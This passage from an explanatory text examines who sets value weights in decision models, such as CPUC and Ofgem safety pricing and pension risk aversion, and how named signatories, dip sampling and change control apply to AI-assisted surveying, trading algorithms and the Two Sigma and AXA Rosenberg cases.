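where μ is the expected return, σ is the volatility (how widely returns swing around their average) and λ is the risk-aversion parameter. λ does the job of a value weight, since it fixes how much extra return the investor wants in exchange for more risk.

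Take the pension scheme with £100 million. As before, shares return 3 percentage points a year more than bonds on average, and bonds move in step with the pensions, so the program can treat them as free of risk. Assume that shares have a volatility of 20%. The best proportion in shares is then

0.03 ÷ (λ × 0.20²) = 0.75 ÷ λ

| λ | Proportion in shares | Extra return expected per year | Loss if shares fall 30% |
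|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 60% | £1.8m | £18m |
| 2.5 | 30% | £0.9m | £9m |
| 5 | 15% | £0.45m | £4.5m |

The trustees' target of 60% in shares amounts to a λ of 1.25, although they may not know the term. Some versions of the formula leave out the division by 2, and in those versions a λ of 1.25 puts only 30% in shares. A manager who copies the setting from one program to another without checking the formula could accidentally halve the scheme's allocation to shares.

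Trustees can avoid this by choosing from the last two columns and letting the program calculate the matching λ. Hardly anyone can say whether 1.25 is the right amount of risk aversion, but most trustees can say whether £1.8 million a year is worth the risk of losing £18 million.

### California's change from weights to dollars

The CPUC decides how much the state's large electricity and gas companies can charge customers, including for safety work. In 2018 it approved a settlement between four utilities, groups representing their customers, and its own public advocate's office. The settlement required each utility to build a weighted sum, which the parties called a multi-attribute value function, with its own ranges and weights. In its *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018), the CPUC acknowledged that each utility's experts chose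 the weights largely subjectively.

The CPUC also required safety to count for at least 40% of the total weight, unless a utility could justify less. The settling parties had called such a minimum "purely cosmetic", because a weight means nothing without its range. Mason Withers, of San Diego Gas & Electric, told a workshop that the minimum was "more of an optics thing". Charles Feinstein, a consultant to the customer groups, agreed with him about the ranges, although those groups had earlier supported letting the regulator choose the safety weight.

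A later example from CPUC staff shows why they were right. It evaluates the same disaster using the 2018 method and then the dollar values that replaced it.

| Consequence | Top of range | Weight | Points | Dollar value per unit | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | 100 deaths | 50% | 10 | $10 million | $200 million |
| 500 million customer-minutes without power | 2 billion minutes | 25% | 6.25 | $2.50 | $1.25 billion |
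| $1 billion of financial loss | $2 billion | 25% | 12.5 | $1 | $1 billion |

Under the 2018 method, one death adds half a point to the total, and so does $40 million of financial loss. These weights therefore imply a price of $40 million per life. If the utility set the top of the safety range at 400 deaths instead of 100, the implied price would fall to $10 million while the safety weight stayed at 50%. By changing the range, a utility could arrive at almost any price and still follow the 40% rule.

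CPUC staff found that real filings often implied values of about $100 million per life, roughly ten times published government and industry figures. At that value, many safety projects look worth their cost.

The CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) abolished the weights, the ranges and the 40% minimum. Utilities must now value deaths in dollars, using the US Department of Transportation's figure, $11.8 million for 2021. A utility may choose another value within a range from the Department of Health and Human Services, $5.4 million to $17.5 million for 2021, if it justifies the choice and shows how its results would differ with the standard figure.

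In the staff example, this change cuts safety's share of the total from 35% to 8%, for the same 20 deaths. State law makes safety the top priority for gas companies, which makes the drop look odd, but the same law also requires reasonable charges, and money is limited. A utility that spends $100 million to prevent one death could prevent ten if it found projects that each prevent one for $10 million.

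Southern California Edison opposed the new method, arguing that putting a specific value on life raises ethical issues. The CPUC replied that the old scores had already priced lives, only less visibly. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody should set a price, but it doesn't settle who should set the price or how high.

The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that supported the change, pointed out that the old method has the advantage of being able to include an aim that nobody has priced. The CPUC agreed, but expected the parties to work out reasonable prices. Until they do, an aim without a price risks counting for nothing. Staff thought the standard value of a life was unsuited to injuries from wildfire smoke and asked for research-based estimates. They also found no usable standard for interruptions to gas supply and recommended the value implied by each utility's last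 filing, which would have meant that the utilities' old weights determined the new dollar figure.

The CPUC has changed the method twice since. In May 2024 it revised the rules on discount rates and on risk scaling, which lets a utility count one fire that kills 50 people as worse than 50 accidents that kill one person each. That weighting is a further value choice. In August 2025 the CPUC closed the proceeding and required utilities to submit unscaled figures, with scaled ones optional. Outsiders can now see how much of a project's case depends on the extra weight the utility gives to large disasters.

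The 2022 decision allowed utilities to consider staff, funding, construction time and weaknesses in the model as well as cost-benefit ratios when choosing projects, as long as they explained their choices. But Energy Central (2025) reports that a CPUC resolution of December 2025 limits the programme for putting power lines underground to projects whose benefits at least equal their costs.

The dollar value assigned to a life can decide whether a project passes. A hypothetical project might cost $100 million and prevent eight deaths, with no other benefits. At $11.8 million per life, its benefit-cost ratio is 0.94 and it fails. At $17.5 million, the top of the range in the 2022 decision, the ratio is 1.4 and it passes.

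### Britain's network risk in pounds

Ofgem, which regulates energy networks in Great Britain, also expresses risk in money, but the network companies write most of the method. Ofgem developed the Network Asset Risk Metric to measure what customers gain when a company replaces or refurbishes equipment. According to Ofgem's *Consultation on issuing updates to Network Asset Risk Metric Handbook* (2025), each company maintains a document explaining how it calculates this risk. For electricity distribution, the common method combines an asset's health, which indicates how likely it is to fail, with the monetary value of a failure's effects on safety, the environment, network performance and the company's finances.

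These sums can affect a company's income. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations NARM Annex* (2021) set risk targets for gas networks and electricity transmission companies, with a mechanism to adjust their allowances and penalise those that delivered too little. A higher price on safety changes which replacements reduce the most risk per pound, and so which equipment a company replaces first. It need not bring the company more money, since the target uses the same prices.

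Ofgem has the final say. It reviewed all the methods early in the price-control period that began in 2021 and asked for improvements, including to how companies value consequences. The companies then proposed changes, and Ofgem consulted on them for a month. Ofgem's *Decision on Modifications to the RIIO-2 Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) Methodologies* (2026) approved them without amendment in March 2026. The five responses all came from network companies and agreed with Ofgem. No consumer group replied, perhaps because few customers would recognise a technical update to a risk metric as a decision about how much their safety is worth.

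All six British electricity distribution groups and Northern Ireland's network operator are revising their common method for use from April 2028, according to the Energy Networks Association. Several key costs that the method uses to calculate the price of a failure still have to be agreed with Ofgem. The proposals would also change the price of some failures because of "a reduced tolerance to the use of SF6 gas", a powerful greenhouse gas that insulates switches. Lower tolerance of a pollutant is a change of values, but it appears among the methodology changes, along with new tables for testing transformer oil.

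Under Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), National Grid Electricity Transmission still reports the Network Asset Risk Metric, but the result now affects only the company's reputation. Separate targets for equipment replace the financial part. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance (RIGs) for Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM)* (2026) sets out how companies in gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution should fill in the new reporting tables.

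### Who should choose

Executives have the most familiar claim to set the weights. They know the budget and will have to deal with the failures. The Institute of Asset Management's position paper on digital tools, IAM (2021), calls value subjective and defines it as the combination of cost, performance and risk that the organisation chooses. ISO 55001 also leaves the criteria to the organisation. California's utilities made a similar argument in 2016, saying that weights are unique to the preferences of the organisation using them.

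This is convincing when the organisation bears the consequences, for example when it chooses between a cheap pump and one that is easier to repair. It is much less convincing when customers pay and the people below the dam carry the risk. A regulated utility also usually earns a return on the money it invests, so putting a high monetary value on life can make more projects look worthwhile and benefit its shareholders. The 2018 settlement kept shareholders' financial interests out of the risk calculation, but the company's employees still chose the weights.

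The weights an organisation chooses may also reflect who had the most influence there. Tan (2024), in *Value Optimisation of Public Infrastructure Assets*, interviewed 24 senior leaders at 20 New Zealand organisations. He found that value was hard to define and that power and politics complicated decisions about assets. He recommends judging assets by their outcomes for society and warns against treating software as a substitute for decision-making.

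Regulators have the legal authority to make a life count the same in San Diego as in San Francisco, but they can also make mistakes. A regulator set the 40% minimum to put safety first, but the rule fixed almost nothing because it ignored the ranges. Ofgem's approvals raise the separate worry that a regulator that mostly reviews the companies' own drafts may never consider a price that no company proposed.

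Engineers and economists are the right people to build the scales, catch double counting and run the swing questions. They can tell a board that a spillway would prevent an estimated 0.2 deaths a year, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many interrupted water supplies should count as much as those deaths. When a utility's experts set the weights because nobody else has, they are in practice making that decision.

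The people who bear the risk have the best moral claim to set the weights, but consulting them is difficult. The value of a statistical life reflects their preferences indirectly, because it is based on what people pay to be safer. But it is an average, and what people can pay depends on their income. In 2016, consultants to California's customer groups considered a public process for setting the weights and concluded that it would take a lot of work and significantly delay the new method. In a vote, thousands of households with unreliable taps could outvote a few dozen families below the dam. A fixed limit on the risk to any one person would protect those families better than a weight.

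A language model could make consultation cheaper by putting swing questions to thousands of customers, explaining the scales and pointing out contradictory answers. It could also produce plausible weights itself, but it has no more standing to choose them than to set the objective. Anyone considering using its weights should at least widen one scale and ask again. If the weights stay the same when the reliability scale goes from 10,000 homes to 20,000, they reflect how important reliability sounds rather than the size of the change being weighed.

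For harm to outsiders, the best arrangement is for a public body to set a price after hearing from the people at risk, and for companies to be allowed to depart from it openly. California's 2022 rules come close, because they specify the source of the figure, limit the alternatives and make the utility show the effect of its choice. Executives can still choose the weights for matters that mainly affect their own organisation. In a pension scheme, the trustees should choose λ as part of the objective.

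Whoever chooses the weights, the organisation should publish the weight at which its ranking changes. A family living below the dam could then see that the spillway is outranked only if safety has a weight below 0.37, and ask the company why it chose 0.3.

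## The named signatory

A family that wants to know why the water company gave safety a weight of only 0.3 needs to know whom to ask. Some rules in both trades therefore require a named signatory, an identified person who accepts responsibility in writing for a system, a change to it or its output. The signature's usefulness depends on what the person accepted responsibility for.

Suppose the pension scheme also owns an office building, and a surveyor signs a valuation of it that relies partly on AI. At the firm that manages the scheme's shares, an officer authorises a rebalancing program before it starts trading. At the end of the year, the firm's senior managers approve a report on whether its trading controls work.

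| What the person signs for | Question the person answers | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single output, such as one valuation | Can the client rely on this result? | Whether the next result will be reliable |
| A system before deployment, such as a rebalancing program | Is the program fit to run when nobody checks each result? | How it behaves in conditions that nobody tested |
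| A periodic statement that controls work | Do the firm's tests, limits and alarms do their job? | Whether any particular trade within the limits was sensible |

People easily confuse signing off a program's results with approving the program itself. A surveyor who has signed 200 sound valuations has not approved the program that helped produce them. Likewise, the officer who authorised a rebalancing program in January has not seen the £4.8 million sale it makes in March.

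### Signing for one output

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates people who value, inspect and manage land and buildings. Its standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* by Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds members and regulated firms worldwide. Ward (2026) points out in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that nobody has to use AI, but surveyors who do must follow the standard. The standard defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. A fixed formula like the water company's weighted sum probably falls outside that definition, even if it strongly influences the result.

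A member or firm first decides whether the AI's output has a "material impact" on the service, based on whether the output can influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has. If a program summarises the main tenant's lease for the surveyor valuing the office building, the impact is material because the valuation relies on the summary. A program that only books the site visit would probably not have a material impact. A member or firm that finds a material impact must record the finding and the reasons for it. The standard doesn't require a record of the opposite finding, so a firm that wrongly decides its AI has no material impact may leave no record to check.

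Before it uses a system with a material impact, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool, considering the alternatives and the risks of error and bias. A standing policy can cover many jobs of the same type. The firm must also keep a register of these systems with each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. The register need not include a person's name, but the firm's policies must set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone who buys or uses AI.

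The surveyor then decides whether the output is reliable and puts the decision in writing. Say the tenant pays £400,000 a year and the lease has ten years to run, so the summary shows £4 million of rent still to come. An unusual break clause, which the summary has missed, lets the tenant leave after two years, so only £800,000 is certain. The written decision has five required parts, which for this summary might read as follows:

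- assumptions: the program received the whole lease, including later amendments;
- areas of concern: it may have missed an unusual clause;
- the reason for the concern: the surveyor has seen it overlook non-standard wording before;
- what could lessen the concern: the surveyor reads the clauses on ending the lease in the original;
- the effect on overall reliability: the summary is usable for the routine terms, but not for the length of the tenancy.

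The last part must include a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. If it can't, the member or firm must tell the client in writing and give at least a summary of the reasons. Here, the surveyor would find the break clause while dealing with the fourth part, which is the main practical benefit of having to write the decision down.

The decision must be made or supervised by "an appropriately qualified and named surveyor who accepts responsibility for its use". A junior colleague can therefore write the document. The named surveyor accepts responsibility for using the summary, but not for how somebody else built or trained the program.

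Before the work starts, the surveyor must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose they will use AI. The contract must explain how clients can contest its use, how they can seek redress, and how, "if at all", they can opt out. Clients can also ask for written information about the reliability decisions. A pension trustee may have to ask to find out that the surveyor had doubts about the lease summary.

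Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, argue that an AI output is not advice until a surveyor applies judgement to it, because the system takes no responsibility for it. They also claim that this judgement becomes more valuable as AI use grows, though RICS, as the surveyors' professional body, has an interest in that conclusion. Their narrower point about responsibility is sound, since a client can complain about a surveyor and RICS can discipline one. But taking responsibility doesn't make the valuation more accurate unless the surveyor also reads the lease.

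### Checking a sample

Writing a decision on every output is impractical if a program values 10,000 homes a month. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that, for automated or high-volume work, scrutinising each output is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals, in which a person checks a random selection of outputs. The standard does not specify a sample size, an interval or an acceptable error rate.

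Simple arithmetic shows what a sample can detect. If a proportion *p* of the outputs are wrong and someone checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of outputs are wrong, checking 50 at random will find at least one error only about 39% of the time, because the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Checking 300 raises the chance of finding an error to about 95%.

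| Outputs that are wrong | 50 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

The chance of detecting errors depends on the number of outputs checked, and hardly at all on the share checked. A firm that checks 1% of its outputs would check 1,000 out of 100,000, which is ample for detecting a 1% error rate. If it had only 1,000 outputs, it would check 10 and miss the same error rate about nine times in ten.

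A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 50 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate one sample in 20 would come up clean. That would mean nearly 600 errors in 10,000 valuations. After 300 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

These figures assume that the surveyor recognises every error. If the surveyor recognises only seven in ten, 300 checks detect a 1% error rate 88% of the time, and about 430 checks are needed to return to 95%.

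The errors may also be concentrated in one type of property. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 homes are flats above shops, and the program values half of these wrongly and all the other homes correctly. The overall error rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 would include about six such flats, three of them valued wrongly. A surveyor who corrects the three and reports an error rate of 1% has missed that the program values half of the flats above shops wrongly. The surveyor should look for what the errors have in common and then take a separate sample of homes of that type.

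Dip samples usually come too late for the client, who may already have lent or spent money based on a wrong valuation. The standard doesn't specify what a firm must do about earlier outputs of the same kind once a sample reveals an error. The firm remains accountable for every output, but no named surveyor has made a decision about the 9,700 valuations outside the sample, so the client depends on whoever decided the program was fit to use for those.

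### Signing for a system

Trading rules put the main human decision before an algorithm is deployed or substantially updated. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its first chapter, *General organisational requirements*, requires clear lines of accountability, including procedures for approving algorithms. Under Article 5, someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and its text of Article 5, in the FCA's *Resilience of trading systems* (2017), is dated 1 January 2021.

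Before deployment, the firm needs testing methods that ensure four things:

- the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner;
- it complies with the firm's obligations under the regulation;
- it complies with the rules and systems of the trading venue;
- it does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and allows someone to switch it off there if necessary.

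The firm must also set limits in advance, such as on the size of orders and positions. The designated person is in effect vouching for all of this. But these requirements mainly protect the market, and only the first has much to do with the client. If the trustees wanted a program to sell shares when they reach 65% of the portfolio, but the firm intends it to sell at 63%, the program could pass every test and still be wrong for the pension scheme.

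Article 5 requires authorisation only for algorithms "leading to order execution". A system that generates trading ideas for a manager, as Man Group's AlphaGPT does, seems to fall outside this requirement as long as a person takes the idea from there. But according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the EU regulator, ESMA, counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any individual parameter of an order, apart from routing and post-trade processing, even where people intervene. A manager who releases each order by hand may therefore still be using a system that needs authorisation. ESMA's February 2026 briefing is non-binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

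Article 5 does not prevent senior management from designating the head of the desk that wrote the algorithm as the signatory. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and the largest investment firms, reduces the risk of a desk approving its own work in *Testing and deployment*. It expects a competent team that did not develop the code to test it, and any variation of an algorithm, such as a version for another region, to have its own tests and approval.

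The UK also controls who may hold this job. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which assigns responsibilities in financial firms to named individuals, some employees need a certificate for their role. The FCA's *The Certification Regime* lists eight such roles, called certification functions, including algorithmic trading. The algorithmic trading function covers staff responsible for approving the deployment, material amendment and monitoring of algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets*. The firm issues the certificate itself, so the certificate records the employer's judgement that the person is fit for the role, not FCA approval.

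IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published guidance on AI and machine learning in 2021. In the first of six measures, it suggests that regulators consider requiring firms to make designated senior managers responsible for overseeing AI from development to monitoring. Those managers should choose a suitably senior individual or group, with the relevant skills and knowledge, to sign off the first deployment and substantial updates. The guidance applies to asset managers and is not limited to systems that place orders, so it could cover a program that only recommends investments.

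The guidance is also easier to avoid because it binds nobody, although Simmons & Simmons' *IOSCO guidance on artificial intelligence for financial services firms* treats it as a sign of best practice. Because it allows a group to sign off, a firm can record that a committee approved a system without recording which members understood it.

### Signing that the controls work

A system that was safe when it was authorised may become unsafe as markets change and staff leave. Article 9 of Regulation 2017/589 therefore requires an annual validation report on the firm's algorithms, approval framework, business continuity arrangements and legal compliance. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit (if the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. The October 2025 changes to the FCA's version of this article mostly replaced references to EU law and left these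 duties in place.

The managers who approve the report are further from the trades than the person who authorised the algorithm. They rely on risk staff to have chosen the right tests and on auditors to have noticed if they didn't. Their signature is most useful when someone has to collect the evidence to obtain it. Under Article 9, the firm must also remedy any deficiencies the report identifies. The United States goes further for brokers' market-access controls by requiring the chief executive to certify them personally each year.

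### Naming the person or the algorithm behind a trade

Investment firms send regulators transaction reports, which under the UK version of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/590 must identify who or what made two kinds of decision. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* (Article 8) requires field 57 to identify the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* (Article 9) requires field 59 to identify the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue, the firm to receive the order, or the conditions of execution.

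If the pension scheme's manager has to report the £4.8 million sale, field 57 might identify the rebalancing algorithm and field 59 a human dealer. The firm gives each algorithm a designation unique to its code or strategy and must use it consistently. The designation must also be "unique over time", so the firm can't reuse an old one for a new program.

The fields are less informative when a person and an algorithm share the work. For execution, the firm must decide which of them was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. Two firms that divide the work the same way could therefore file different answers. For investment decisions, Article 8 covers how to choose between several people but not between a person and an algorithm. If the algorithm proposes a sale and a manager approves it in ten seconds, the article doesn't settle which of them made the decision.

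New UK rules will replace these articles on 3 April 2028, and the FCA is already supervising some areas flexibly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026). The new rules, set out in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), move the two identifications to fields 51 and 52. Where more than one person or algorithm takes an investment decision, the firm will have to determine "the person taking the primary responsibility". Read literally, this would require the firm to name a human for every shared investment decision. But the wording may be loose, because the matching rule on execution uses "person" in one sentence and "person or algorithm" in the next.

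Under guidance in the same instrument, the person with primary responsibility should have some practical involvement in the decisions. Senior managers who have little to do with individual trades may therefore be the wrong people to name, which should discourage a firm from listing its chief investment officer for 10,000 trades the officer never saw.

Trading venues report trades on behalf of members that don't have to report for themselves, such as some foreign firms. From 2028, a venue can enter the code NPEX in these reports to show that a human made the decision, without identifying the person. If an algorithm made the decision, the venue must still identify it. The FCA explains in *PS26/15* that collecting personal details may deter foreign firms from UK markets and that the data is prone to error. If it needs a name, it plans to get it from the firm or through other authorities.

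The two fields are meant to help regulators detect market abuse, and the EU gives the same reason for requiring similar identifiers from crypto-asset firms in Regulation 2025/1140, as reproduced by Springlex (2025). Neither field records that anyone has accepted responsibility. When a report identifies only an algorithm, the regulator has to consult the firm's own records to find out who authorised it.

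### Portfolio managers and engineers

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form N-1A, which sets out what a mutual fund's prospectus must contain, requires most funds to name the people primarily responsible for day-to-day management of the portfolio. If a team shares the job, the fund can limit the list to the five members with the most significant responsibility. Investors can then judge the managers' experience and sell if one they trust leaves.

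The managers named in a fund's prospectus don't sign for any particular trade or program. The fund must name them even if a model picks its shares. Investors can learn from the prospectus whom to ask, but they can't tell from it what those managers have checked, or whether they question the model's choices or just keep it running.

The personal seal that licensed professional engineers in the United States put on drawings and reports is much closer to a signature in the full sense. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign documents on subjects they lack competence in, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. That is stricter than the RICS standard, which lets surveyors accept responsibility for the output of a program they had no part in directing, provided they judge it reliable. An engineer who receives a finished bridge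 design from someone else's software can't meet the engineers' rule just by finding nothing wrong with it.

An engineer can also stop the work by withholding the seal, because building authorities commonly refuse structural drawings without one. A surveyor who rejects a lease summary can read the lease instead. A rejected trading algorithm stays off only as long as senior management supports the person who rejected it.

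### When a signature becomes a formality

The obvious objection to all these rules is that people sign things they haven't checked. A surveyor who signs 400 AI-assisted valuations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The client gains little from those signatures, even though the firm has a name on every document.

Even engineers have put their seal on drawings without doing the necessary calculations. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from their rods, which doubled the load on a connection. The Missouri Court of Appeals recounted in *Duncan v Missouri Board for Architects* (1988) that the engineers' firm had stamped drawings showing the change, although nobody there had calculated whether the connection could carry the load.

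AI makes it easier to produce documents that look finished. Sawhney and colleagues cite a public database that had collected more than 1,300 cases by early 2026, typically court filings with AI-generated material such as invented citations. The count does not measure how common the problem is, since nobody counts the filings that lawyers checked properly, and some cases came from people representing themselves. But the cases show that some people don't check a document even when they sign it and a judge will read it.

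A signature is useful only if the signatory has the time and information to assess what they are signing, and the power to refuse. Existing rules provide for these conditions unevenly.

Of the things a signatory needs, time is the least protected. If checking one valuation takes 20 minutes, a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, or about two-thirds of a surveyor's working month. Someone who already has a full caseload will probably do the checks poorly. The RICS standard limits the number of outputs to check but does not guarantee any time for checking them. Regulation 2017/589 requires enough skilled staff and enough resources for developing and testing algorithms, but does not tie either to the workload of the person who authorises the algorithms.

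The rules on information are better. A surveyor needs the original documents and an understanding of how the program tends to fail. The RICS standard requires members who use AI to understand its limitations and failure modes, and the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as gaps in the training data. But if the supplier refuses to answer, the firm only has to record the risk and can still use the program. The named surveyor should then treat the missing answer as a reason for concern when judging reliability.

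The person who authorises a trading algorithm needs the test results, including the failures, and an explanation of how the test environment differs from the live market. The PRA expects the testing documents to include any material differences. Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to have staff with enough technical knowledge of the algorithms, and a firm that buys its software must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet its own obligations. Compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, which may allow them to ask questions but is often too little for them to recognise a bad answer.

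The power to refuse is implied more often than stated. A person who must authorise a deployment can presumably decline, but Article 5 does not stop senior management from then designating someone more willing to approve it. Article 3 explicitly requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge traders, but only where trading becomes disorderly or suggests market abuse. It doesn't help a risk officer who merely thinks an algorithm is a poor investment for the pension scheme. The RICS standard supports refusal through the duty to tell the client when an output is unfit for use. A manager who quietly overruled the surveyor would have to explain why the client received no such notice.

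These needs also call for different signatories. A senior executive can stop a launch but may not understand the code, while the developer who understands it may not be able to stop the launch. IOSCO favours seniority and the FCA's guidance on transaction reports favours practical involvement, but they deal with different decisions. For an individual trade, the firm should name someone close enough to it to know why it happened. For a new system, the signatory should be senior enough to delay the launch and should have a report from testers who don't work for the system's developers.

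A firm can check whether its signatures have become a formality by comparing refusals with errors. If a surveyor has approved 5,000 outputs and rejected none, and a later dip sample suggests that 1% were wrong, about 50 errors went out under that surveyor's name. Before blaming the surveyor, the firm should look at how much time it allowed for each output and how it treated the last person who refused to sign.

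## Approving changes to a system in use

The officer who authorised the pension scheme's rebalancing program in January approved one version of it for one purpose. By March, a colleague may have edited a threshold, or the portfolio manager may have started using the program for a second fund. The January approval covers neither change, so the firm also needs change control, a procedure for deciding who may alter a system already in use.

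A system can change in four ways after its launch:

- Someone edits a parameter, such as the 63% at which the program starts to sell shares.
- Someone retrains a model, so that the software recalculates its internal numbers from newer data. A water company might do this every year, after adding the latest bursts.
- The incoming data changes. If a new repair contractor logs small leaks as bursts, the mains in its area will seem to be getting worse.
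- The permitted use widens. Engineers who first treated a ranking as advice may let the program issue work orders for small pipes.

The last two are easy to miss, because nobody touches the code.

### From request to rollback

Suppose an analyst at the water company wants to retrain its failure model on three more years of burst records. A full approval process has seven steps.

1. Request: the analyst writes down what will change, why, and which decisions it could affect.
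2. Classification: someone else decides whether the change is minor, substantial or urgent, and whether it alters a value choice. The answer determines how much testing the change needs and who must sign, so an author who classifies their own work can avoid both.
3. Independent test: a person who did not write the change runs the old and new versions on the same data. If the budget covers 40 mains and the new version swaps six of them, the tester looks for the reason for each swap.
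4. Approval: someone other than the author accepts or refuses the change after seeing the results, including any swap that nobody could explain.
5. Logged release: the company records the exact version, the time, the author and the approver. It also checks that every machine is running the new version, which the US broker Knight Capital failed to do in 2012.
6. Review: after a few months, the tester compares what happened with what the request predicted.
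7. Rollback: the company keeps the previous version ready to run, with its settings, and names the people who may restore it.

Control over changes depends on who can write to the live system. If analysts can edit the running model directly, they can skip the approval steps.

The approval rules for trading algorithms already require parts of this process, and ESMA interpreted them in 2026 as also covering updates to some tools whose orders a dealer releases by hand. EU Regulation 2017/589 leaves firms to decide which updates are "substantial" enough to need authorisation, whereas the PRA's expectations apply to any variation. For surveyors, the review dates in the RICS register won't show an update made the week after a review.

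Firms' practices seem to lag behind the rules. The CFA Institute article cites a 2025 FCA review that found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing at algorithmic trading firms.

### Who approves which change

A technical approver can sign off on a change if evidence could show whether it is right. The owner of the objective must approve any change to the relative weight of different aims, the acceptable level of risk, who bears that risk, or what the software may do without human approval.

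| Change | Pension scheme | Water company | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Convert a risk figure into the right unit | Fix the recorded material of a pipe | Technical approver, who also tells the owner what the error did |
| Updating an estimate | Use newer data on how sharply shares swing | Retrain the failure model | Technical approver, if the effect on results stays below an agreed size |
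| Filling a gap in the data | Assume a price for a property that rarely sells | Assume a failure rate for pipes with no history | Owner decides how cautious to be; technical approver applies it |
| Changing a weight, scale or limit | Raise the permitted drift above three points | Count a hospital as 2,000 homes instead of 500 | Trustees; board |
| Widening the use | Let orders go out without a manager's release | Let the program issue work orders | Trustees; board |

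Updates to an estimate need a size limit because a purely technical change can still redirect a lot of money. Swapping six mains in a programme of 40 changes 15% of the year's work, and some of the mains dropped may have been next in line for years. The board might ask to see any update that changes more than 10% of the programme. It could then ask whether the company had promised the work to anyone, though it would not check the statistics.

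Limiting the size of changes that can be made without approval may also encourage staff to make several small ones. The CFA Institute article uses the term "governance drift" for software gradually gaining autonomy without a matching increase in oversight. In its examples, staff widen parameters to reduce the number of overrides and never tighten them again, or extend a system to new uses because it "seems to work". Suppose the pension scheme's manager may widen the permitted drift by up to 10% at a time without asking the trustees. Eight 10% increases would raise it from 3 percentage points to 6.4, so shares could reach 66.4% of the portfolio before the program sold any. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change against the last figure the trustees approved rather than the current setting.

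The article recommends that firms approve limits and thresholds through the same channels as their investment policy statements, and that investment committees regularly see how often a system operates close to its limits. Both recommendations are one writer's opinion and are not binding, but the second would take little effort and would give trustees early warning of a request to widen the limits.

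### Two Sigma

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases against investment firms that lost control of their models. In the most recent case, the SEC's main allegation is that a model developer changed live models without permission.

Two Sigma traded for clients using models that forecast how securities would perform. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models that he had built or helped to build. According to the SEC, his changes made them replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, but he told the firm that their forecasts were unique. He allegedly gained millions of dollars in incentive pay.

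Copying a forecast can shift a portfolio even if nobody edits a weight. If four models count equally and one becomes a copy of another, the copied forecast's influence rises from a quarter to half. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. The firm repaid them.

Two Sigma could have stopped this earlier. According to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, employees identified vulnerabilities in some of the models in March 2019, 32 months before the first change that the SEC attributes to Wu. The firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also faulted the firm's supervision of Wu. Routinely comparing the models' forecasts might have exposed the copies, since forecasts from two supposedly independent models should not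 keep matching.

The firm settled for $90 million in January 2025. The case also covered terms that might deter departing staff from reporting wrongdoing. The CFA Institute article says the researcher modified live models for nearly four years, but the SEC's dates for Wu span 21 months. The longer period is closer to the time the firm left a known weakness open.

In September 2025 the SEC sued Wu, seeking repayment, a penalty and a ban on working with investment advisers. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day and described him as a fugitive, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

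### AXA Rosenberg

At AXA Rosenberg, two programmers accidentally changed how much one kind of risk counted. The firm's model had one part that valued companies, one that measured risk, and an optimiser that balanced the two to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and the programmers wrote the code linking it to the optimiser. Some of the risk model's components reported risk in decimals and others in percentages, and the code failed to convert them, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). A 5% risk entered as 0.05 would therefore appear a hundred times smaller than the same risk entered as 5.

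The error mainly hid common factor risks, such as the risk that a whole industry falls together. In effect, it cut the weight on those risks to almost nothing, which no client or manager had chosen. Clients complained that their portfolios held too much in some industries.

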